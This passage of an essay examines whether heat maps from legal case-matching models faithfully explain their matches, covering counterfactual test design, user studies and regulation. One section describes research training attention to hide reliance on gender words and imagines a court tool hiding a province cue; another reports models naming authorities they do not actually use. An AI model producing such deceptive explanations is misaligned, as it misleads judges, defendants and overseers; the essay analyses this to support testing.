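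The learned weights are more informative than the scores. In the vector comparison, reasoning received a weight of 0.37, facts 0.33, the decision 0.27 and issues only 0.04. Arulanandam and de Silva credit the system's success partly to its use of reasoning and issues, but issues have little influence on this comparison. They have more influence in the word matching, where their weight is 0.29. The reasoning may already cover the issues, so comparing both adds little. Short descriptions of issues may also be too similar for their vectors to differ much.

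A section called "issues" might not contain the points in dispute. *ReaKase-8B* collects its issues by taking every sentence with a placeholder for a cited precedent. This shortcut is sensible for Canadian judgments, where courts cite precedents on contested points, but it also includes citations for routine propositions and leaves out any dispute the court settled without citing a case.

*LegalSearchLM* (2025) treats retrieval as generating the legal elements of a case, and includes a benchmark with a stricter definition of relevance. If two defendants charged with assault both claim self-defence and the court accepts only one claim, the benchmark counts the cases as different, even though the charge, the events and the disputed point may all match. This definition suits a judge who wants comparable outcomes, but a defence lawyer might need both cases, one to rely on and one to distinguish.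 *TriBench-Ko* (2026) includes a related task in which a language model receives a set of retrieved cases and must separate the leading authorities from those only superficially similar.

### Language models and their stated reasons

A language model can compare two cases and explain the comparison in words, which an interaction matrix can't do. Both abilities need testing.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested the comparison with 253 pairs of artificial trade secret cases for each task. The models received lists of factors instead of stories, so similar wording could not help them. All the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every distinction between the cases. The next task was to find the *significant* distinctions, which a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent can't play down. In the earlier example, the missing deception in *Bribed* would not be significant, because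 bribery also shows improper means. On this task, the share of fully correct answers fell to between 11% and 34%.

The strict scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if any distinction is wrong, explains only part of the drop. GPT-5 judged single distinctions correctly 92% of the time. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and eight independent judgments at that rate would all be right about half the time. The models seem to have had extra trouble keeping the whole comparison organized. They date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but the test still separates two skills that a single accuracy figure for case matching would combine.

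Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested the explanations of seven open models. They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority in the question. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. They told each model to name the authority it relied on.

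The models named the right authority in 67 to 100% of their answers, but on the European and US Supreme Court tasks, changing the authority changed the verdict in only 30 to 77% of cases. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither, so Sadhu and colleagues also built a subset in which the correct answers differ. Verdicts can also change for reasons other than the authority. For five of the models, rewording the Article 8 question without changing its meaning altered 14 to 23% of verdicts, while changing the article altered 31 to 59%.

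Their lowest figures, 0 to 22%, come from a different test and are harder to interpret. The models had to choose which of five holdings a court had cited, and the researchers replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe". The surrounding text stayed the same, so a model that used it properly should have given the same answer.

*RFEval* (2026) intervenes at another point, using reasoning with a planted flaw. In its legal examples, the flaws include applying the wrong legal test and ignoring a critical fact. Either kind of intervention could test a model's explanation of a match. If the explanation is that two cases match because Article 348 applies to both, replacing the article in one case should undo the match.

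### Changing one legal condition at a time

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAIL-MC, which was built for judgment prediction but is the closest published test to the one that case matching needs. It contains 11,478 pairs of Chinese case descriptions covering 261 criminal charges. In one description of each pair, the facts establish the charge. The other keeps the facts as close as possible but changes one decisive condition so that the charge fails. The condition can concern the elements of the offence, whether the act was unlawful, or whether the defendant was culpable. A language model that finds the defendant guilty in both descriptions has missed the condition.

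Wang and colleagues score both false guilty and false not-guilty verdicts, because a model can avoid false guilty verdicts by predicting guilt less often. Adjusting a model's internal state enough to correct false guilty verdicts also tended to weaken the correct guilty verdicts in the paired cases.

CAIL-MC tests whether one case fits one charge. A matching test has to edit one case and keep the comparison case fixed. The credit card example can supply the first edit. In the query, the defendant stole a card from a colleague's desk and withdrew money with it. One comparison case is a theft, and the other is a fraud committed with a card the defendant had found.

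| Edit to the query | Prediction | Interaction matrix | A model that uses only fact overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stole from a desk" becomes "found on the floor" | The theft stops matching and the fraud starts to match | The sentence about getting the card moves away from the theft and towards the fraud | Changes little |
| A different story with the same legal elements | Stays the same | The same legal points remain closest | Scores fall and matches may disappear |
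| The same events with a different disputed point | Depends on the labelling rule | The sentence about the dispute gets a new closest counterpart, or none | Changes little |

For the first edit, suppose the sentence about getting the card has a raw score of −2 against the corresponding sentence in the theft case and −6 against the one in the fraud case. The edit should roughly swap these two scores. The sentence about withdrawing the money should keep its scores, because that part of the case hasn't changed. In a model such as LCM-LAI, the recurrent network may spread some of the change to neighbouring rows.

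The second edit might have the defendant take the card from a swimming pool locker and spend the money on jewellery. Raw scores could reasonably fall a little, but the sentence about taking the card should still match the sentence about taking property in the theft case more closely than any other sentence in that case, and the label should not change.

The third edit needs a case with a real dispute, such as the drugs in the safe. In the original, the defendant denies knowing what the safe contained, and the court in the comparison case decides the same question. In the edited version, the defendant admits knowing but disputes the weight of the drugs. Both versions describe drug possession, so a dataset that labels by offence should keep the match. Under MUSER's scoring, the comparison case is no longer relevant because it doesn't share the key dispute. The matrix should change under either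 rule, because the sentence about knowledge no longer has a counterpart. Only the raw scores, not the attention weights, can show this change reliably.

Another version could keep the dispute but reverse the court's answer, as in the self-defence example. The correct label again depends on the purpose of the search, so the test designers would have to choose that purpose before asking experts for labels.

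### Controls and scoring

Each edit needs a control that changes about as many words without changing the legal outcome, such as moving the card from the colleague's desk to a drawer. If the control moves the prediction as much as the decisive edit, the model is only sensitive to wording. The outcome must also depend on the edited fact, which Steging and colleagues ensured by satisfying every other condition. In a judgment, this requires removing the court's conclusion and any later sentence that repeats the original fact. Otherwise, the model could still find "theft" in the court's reasoning.

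It makes more sense to call an edit minimal when it changes one legal condition, and lawyers confirm that the others stay the same, than when it changes few words. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the "smallest" change depends on a measure of similarity that is often contentious. Changing 49 grams of methamphetamine to 51 alters only one number but also changes the minimum prison term, while turning a theft into a fraud may require a whole new sentence of text.

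A model should get credit only if it is right both before and after the edit. If 100 decisive edits each turn a match into a mismatch, a model that always predicts a match gets half of the 200 predictions right but none of the 100 pairs. Some edits should also turn a mismatch into a match. Otherwise a model could learn to predict a mismatch whenever text is slightly unnatural, as edited text often is.

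Tests should score the matrix and the prediction separately. If the matrix changes correctly but the label doesn't, the matrix reflects the legal difference but later layers have not used it. If the label changes correctly but the matrix doesn't, the information must be reaching the classifier by another route, so the matrix doesn't explain the new label. When both change correctly, erasing the changed cells can show whether the new label depends on them.

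Such edits could also serve as training data, as the cases with one failed condition did for the welfare networks. But a model trained on thousands of card cases might learn only that "stole" goes with theft and "found" with fraud. The test should therefore describe the same acts in other words, such as slipping a card out of a coat in a cloakroom, and include legal conditions that the training edits did not change.

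## How heat maps can mislead judges and the public

Researchers give two reasons for offering heat maps to judges and the public. Xu and colleagues write that interpretability gives the public accurate legal knowledge and helps judges by offering "professional argument logic". Huang (2025), in *Integrating Attention Mapping and Legal Prior Knowledge for Interpretable Legal Reasoning*, calls a legal classifier's heat map the model's "thinking path" and expects such displays to increase public trust.

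A good heat map could show a defendant that his case depended on how he got a credit card, or help a judge find the passage where an earlier court dealt with the same plea. Lawyers also seem to like such displays. The tool in *LegalVis* (2022) suggests precedents that a document may rely on without citing. Six legal experts tried it, and some named its similarity colours or highlighted excerpts as the most helpful part.

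In Huang's model, though, part of the "thinking path" comes from the designer. The program mixes the learned attention weights $A$ with a matrix $P$ of links between facts and legal provisions:

$$A' = \beta A + (1-\beta)P$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, a cell with a learned weight of 0.1 and a designer's value of 0.9 appears in the map as 0.5. The map then looks more like legal reasoning, regardless of what the model has learned.

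### Two assaults and a confession

Suppose a court is trying a woman who hit a neighbour with a bottle. She admits the blow but says he was swinging a spade at her. The court's software finds an earlier case in which a man hit a customer with a chair, confessed, and argued that the injury was too slight to be a crime. That court rejected this argument and sentenced him to ten months. Both texts contain the standard statement that the defendant confessed truthfully and may receive a lighter sentence.

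The software predicts a match and shows these scores, on a scale where 1 is the highest:

| | Blow with a chair | Confession and leniency | Argument about the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blow with a bottle | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Confession and leniency | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Claim of self-defence | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The darkest cell links the two confessions. A judge who treats this link as a legal reason might decide that the cases are alike in the ways that matter and start from a sentence of ten months. But a confession affects only the punishment, and the woman should receive no punishment if she acted in lawful self-defence, a question the earlier court never considered.

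The pale row for self-defence may also mislead the judge into thinking that the cases raise no dispute worth comparing, or that the woman's claim is weak. The low scores mean only that the model detected no similar sentence in the earlier case. Here the earlier case has no such sentence, but the model of Xu and colleagues also gave low scores to a plea that did have a counterpart. If the map showed attention weights, which are relative, one cell in the row would still be darkest, and the judge might think that the earlier court had dealt with self-defence.

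The defendant might conclude from the same heat map that the software treats her as guilty because she confessed, and wish she had kept quiet. A journalist might report that a computer had found a nearly identical case that ended in prison, or that the court's software penalises honesty.

Nobody can establish any of this from the map, which looks the same whether or not the match depends on the confession. The worry about the confession could still be partly right. If erasing the confession cell turned the match into a mismatch, the software would be choosing precedents by a stock phrase, and the journalist would have something worth reporting.

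### Blank areas and missing text

Legal professionals can read blank areas of a heat map as evidence that nothing relevant is there. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tested highlights with two legal editors at Thomson Reuters who check computer-written summaries of lawsuits. Darker blue marked words that received more attention from the model. One editor saw only light blue and no injuries, and felt confident because "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". This reasoning holds only if the model gives visible attention to every injury a complaint mentions.

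The program also had no attention scores for anything after the first 4,800 tokens (whole words in this model), so it set the rest to zero. At about 300 words a page, that limit falls around page 16, roughly the average length of the test documents. But the editors' cases can run to 100 pages, and the last 84 pages of such a case would have no highlights, regardless of what they contained. One participant nevertheless said that the system "did look at whole case", and trusted it more for that reason even when it was wrong.

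A case-matching tool with a limit of 15 sentences can cause the same mistake in court. Suppose the earlier judgment has 98 sentences and rules on self-defence in the seventieth. A defence lawyer searches the map for that ruling, finds no dark cell, and advises her client that the case is no help. But the map has no column for that sentence. Even a pale cell would mean that the model had compared the sentence, but nothing on the map shows that text is missing.

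### One good example

Suppose a defence lawyer objects that a match ignores her client's plea, and the prosecutor responds with a heat map from the software's manual in which every pair of sentences that experts aligned is dark. The judge may assume this map is typical, but the supplier may have chosen it because it was unusually good. Even if the tool produced perfect maps for only 10% of case pairs, a test set of 500 pairs would give the supplier about 50 to choose from.

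Xu and colleagues were more candid than this, since the one pair they published includes a miss. But even a small random sample would be far more informative. If a tool made errors in 10% of its maps, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of containing no errors.

### Retrieved cases change sentences

Mistakes about similar cases matter because those cases influence what people decide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, asked 94 Chinese students of criminal law to sentence the defendants in four cases. Most of the students had already passed the national judicial exam. For each case, they saw six earlier cases. The control group saw two with light sentences, two with medium and two with harsh. The light group saw no harsh sentences, and the harsh group saw no light ones.

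After excluding five students who had finished implausibly fast, Wang and colleagues found these average sentences, in months:

| Crime | Light group | Control group | Harsh group | Original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 156 |

For robbery, rape and murder, the harsh group gave significantly longer sentences than the control group. The light group's sentences did not differ significantly from the control group's. Wang and colleagues made twelve comparisons, and only the difference between the harsh and light groups for robbery would remain significant under a threshold strict enough to account for that number. But the harsh group had the longest average sentence for all four crimes, so the general effect is believable.

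Some students also reacted to the injury case in the other direction. Six of the 32 in the harsh group and four of the 30 in the control group chose supervision or short detention, the mildest penalties available, while nobody in the light group did. In interviews, some of these students explained that the defendant's conduct looked mild beside the retrieved cases. They had in effect distinguished the precedents, and a heat map that darkens only similarities does not help with this.

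The students did not see any heat maps, so the experiment did not measure their effect. The results do suggest that a defendant could spend months longer in prison if a judge is persuaded to accept the wrong case as similar.

### Highlighting, speed and confidence

The few tests of attention highlighting on legal tasks disagree. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021), Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues trained an attention network to predict legal decisions and highlighted the text with the highest weights. The highlights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy among 61 participants. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (2020), Branting calls that attempt ineffective and argues that explanations need concepts with a legal meaning or a basis in the facts. He proposes first predicting such concepts from the text, then using them to predict the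 decision.

The two editors in the Thomson Reuters test worked faster with attention highlights, taking a median of 83 seconds per summary compared with 148 without. This is weak evidence that the highlights helped, because one editor's median without highlights fell from 132 seconds in the first round to 72 three weeks later, on different cases. Practice or easier cases can evidently change an editor's speed as much as the highlights appeared to.

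Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, ran a much larger test with the same kind of highlights. They gave 206 American law students three legal complaints with computer-written summaries, added highlights for a randomly chosen group, and recorded which lines were on the screen each second. The highlights did not significantly change how the students divided their time between parts of a document. In one of the three complaints, students with highlights moved through the text more uniformly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that a 2024 paper by Nielsen and colleagues, also with 206 law students, found that highlighting cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality.

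The students did not skip the text without highlights, which is reassuring. But screen time doesn't measure what a reader concludes. A judge could read both judgments to the end and still think the darkest cell gives the reason for the match.

An explanation can also raise people's confidence in a prediction without giving them a reason for it, which helps only if the prediction warrants that confidence. In *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022), 138 people with legal training rated their confidence in a predicted decision before and after seeing SHAP scores for parts of the input. The judges' confidence rose markedly, but some other groups' confidence hardly changed.

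### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can both help and harm. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI system suggesting answers. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the suggestion and 72.5% when a language model also explained it. With those explanations, they accepted 89.2% of the system's correct answers but failed to correct more than half of its wrong ones.

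*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce such over-reliance if they make an answer much easier to verify, or if people have an incentive to put in the effort. A heat map does little to make verification easier. To check a dark cell, a judge still has to read both sentences, work out which legal point they are supposed to share, and decide whether it matters.

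The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built with court staff in Los Angeles, produces output that is easier to check than a heat map. It reviews requests for default judgment in debt cases, where the defendant has usually not responded. For each of seven legal requirements, it recommends whether to treat the requirement as met and links to the relevant quotes or tables. A clerk can look in the file and find that a claim such as "the file contains no signed declaration" is false, but a dark cell in a heat map offers no specific claim to check. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those who worked unaided. The trial did not separate the benefit of the citations from that of the recommendations, because it compared the tool only with unaided work.

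A display can even improve people's decisions without describing any real model, so a benefit to users does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without professional expertise to decide on parole. When participants saw a recommendation with a graphic about the AI system's possible ethnic bias, their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias than their unaided ones. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance and generated the bias figures at random. The warning may have made people more careful, and balanced recommendations alone accounted for much of the improvement.

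The public may not notice whether judges check a model's output. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered machine decisions less fair than human ones, but overall the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even minimally. It closed completely among White and conservative participants and only partly in some other groups. If a minimal review is enough to reassure people, a heat map attached to a judgment might reassure them too, whether or not the judge had examined it.

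### Attention trained to hide a cue

The misleading maps described so far are accidents. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced them on purpose. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. During training they added a penalty for attention to words such as "she" and "Mr":

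$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention on the forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If those words receive half the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$. If they receive a thousandth, it is $0.001\lambda$. The model can therefore avoid nearly all the penalty by moving its attention elsewhere while still using the words.

In a model with a recurrent network, attention on the gender words fell from 50.3% to below 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained on texts without the gender words reached only 93.3%. The recurrent network lets the model avoid the penalty while still using the gender words, because it passes information from "she" to neighbouring words before the attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues also tested a simpler task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns. When they set the attention on the pronouns to zero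 after training, the model was still right more than 99% of the time.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention, but none when they came from manipulated attention. They trusted the two sets of highlights almost equally, with ratings of 3.00 and 2.67 out of 4. Three people is a very small sample, but the manipulation of the weights does not depend on their judgments.

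The supplier of a court tool could train its model with a penalty that keeps the heat map pale wherever a defendant's home province appears. Many case-matching models have recurrent layers, which could still carry information about the province through the cells for other words. Erasing the pale cells would then change the result little, so the province would seem not to matter. To detect its influence, a tester has to change the province in the text and run the whole model again.

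### Rules in China and the European Union

The question is most pressing in China. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe national and local initiatives there that use software to find similar cases and generate draft judgments. American courts have been more cautious, partly because of their early experience with risk assessment tools and their concern for due process.

The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance on similar cases also requires judges to describe a compulsory search during deliberations and in the trial report, or to write a separate report on it. The account must cover the platform and method, the results, the disputed points of the pending case, and whether the court followed the cases it found. A heat map cannot replace this account. In the assault example, the judge would have to list self-defence as a disputed point, however pale its row in the heat map was.

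In December 2022 the same court issued opinions on the use of AI in the judicial system. They limit AI to assisting judges, who remain responsible for decisions and may choose not to use it. They also call for systems that the responsible bodies can review in an explainable, testable and verifiable way, and for a plain description of each tool's functions, performance and limits. A faithful explanation would serve these aims, but the opinions do not define faithfulness or set a test for it.

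The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. A case-matching tool built for judges would probably qualify, although its supplier might seek an exemption by arguing that it only does preparatory work. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for such systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

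Under those duties, suppliers must make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and must state its accuracy and known limits. The people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act also gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that affect them. An explanation that misstated that role would hardly be meaningful. But the Act does not require a heat map to pass a faithfulness test, and a supplier could comply without showing one.

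American credit law addresses this more directly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that its rules on refusing credit require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision, which amounts to requiring faithfulness.

### What a responsible display would state

A court does not have to wait for such a rule. For the two assault cases, the page with the heat map could carry a notice like this one, with invented figures:

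| Subject | Notice |
|---|---|
| Score | Similarity of two sentences as learned by the model, from −1 to 1. It does not measure legal importance. |
| Errors | In tests, the tool found 90% of the matching constitutive elements that experts had marked, 60% of the key circumstances and 20% of the disputes. |
| Omitted text | The tool compared 15 of the 98 sentences in the earlier judgment. It did not process the ruling on the injury's severity. |
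| Intervention test | Erasing the link between the confessions lowers the probability of a match from 0.81 to 0.44. Erasing similar cells typically lowers it by 0.02. |

A judge who saw the last line would know that the match depends on the confessions and could set the earlier case aside. The notice should name the faithfulness test used for that line, since different tests can give conflicting results. It should also report how the match changes when someone edits the text, because erasing cells in the matrix can miss a hidden cue.

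The notice needs to report error rates separately for each type of rationale sentence, or the many easy matches between confessions will hide the failures on disputes. ELAM has enough disputes to calculate a separate rate for them. If the dispute sentences in its 500 test pairs have counterparts as often as other rationale sentences do, experts have marked roughly 170 matching pairs of them. A measured success rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The notice also needs to report the share of dark cells that experts did not mark.

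For contested points, text would be safer than shading. The software could list each point that the parties contest in the pending case and, beside it, either quote the passage where the earlier court decided the same point or print "no counterpart found in the text compared". A judge can check a quotation in a minute, and the defendant's lawyer can challenge it. The judge should write the list of contested points before opening the heat map, to avoid leaving out an issue such as self-defence because its row is pale.

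Heat maps shown to the public also need a note in large type explaining that a match means the software rates two cases as similar and is not a finding of guilt.
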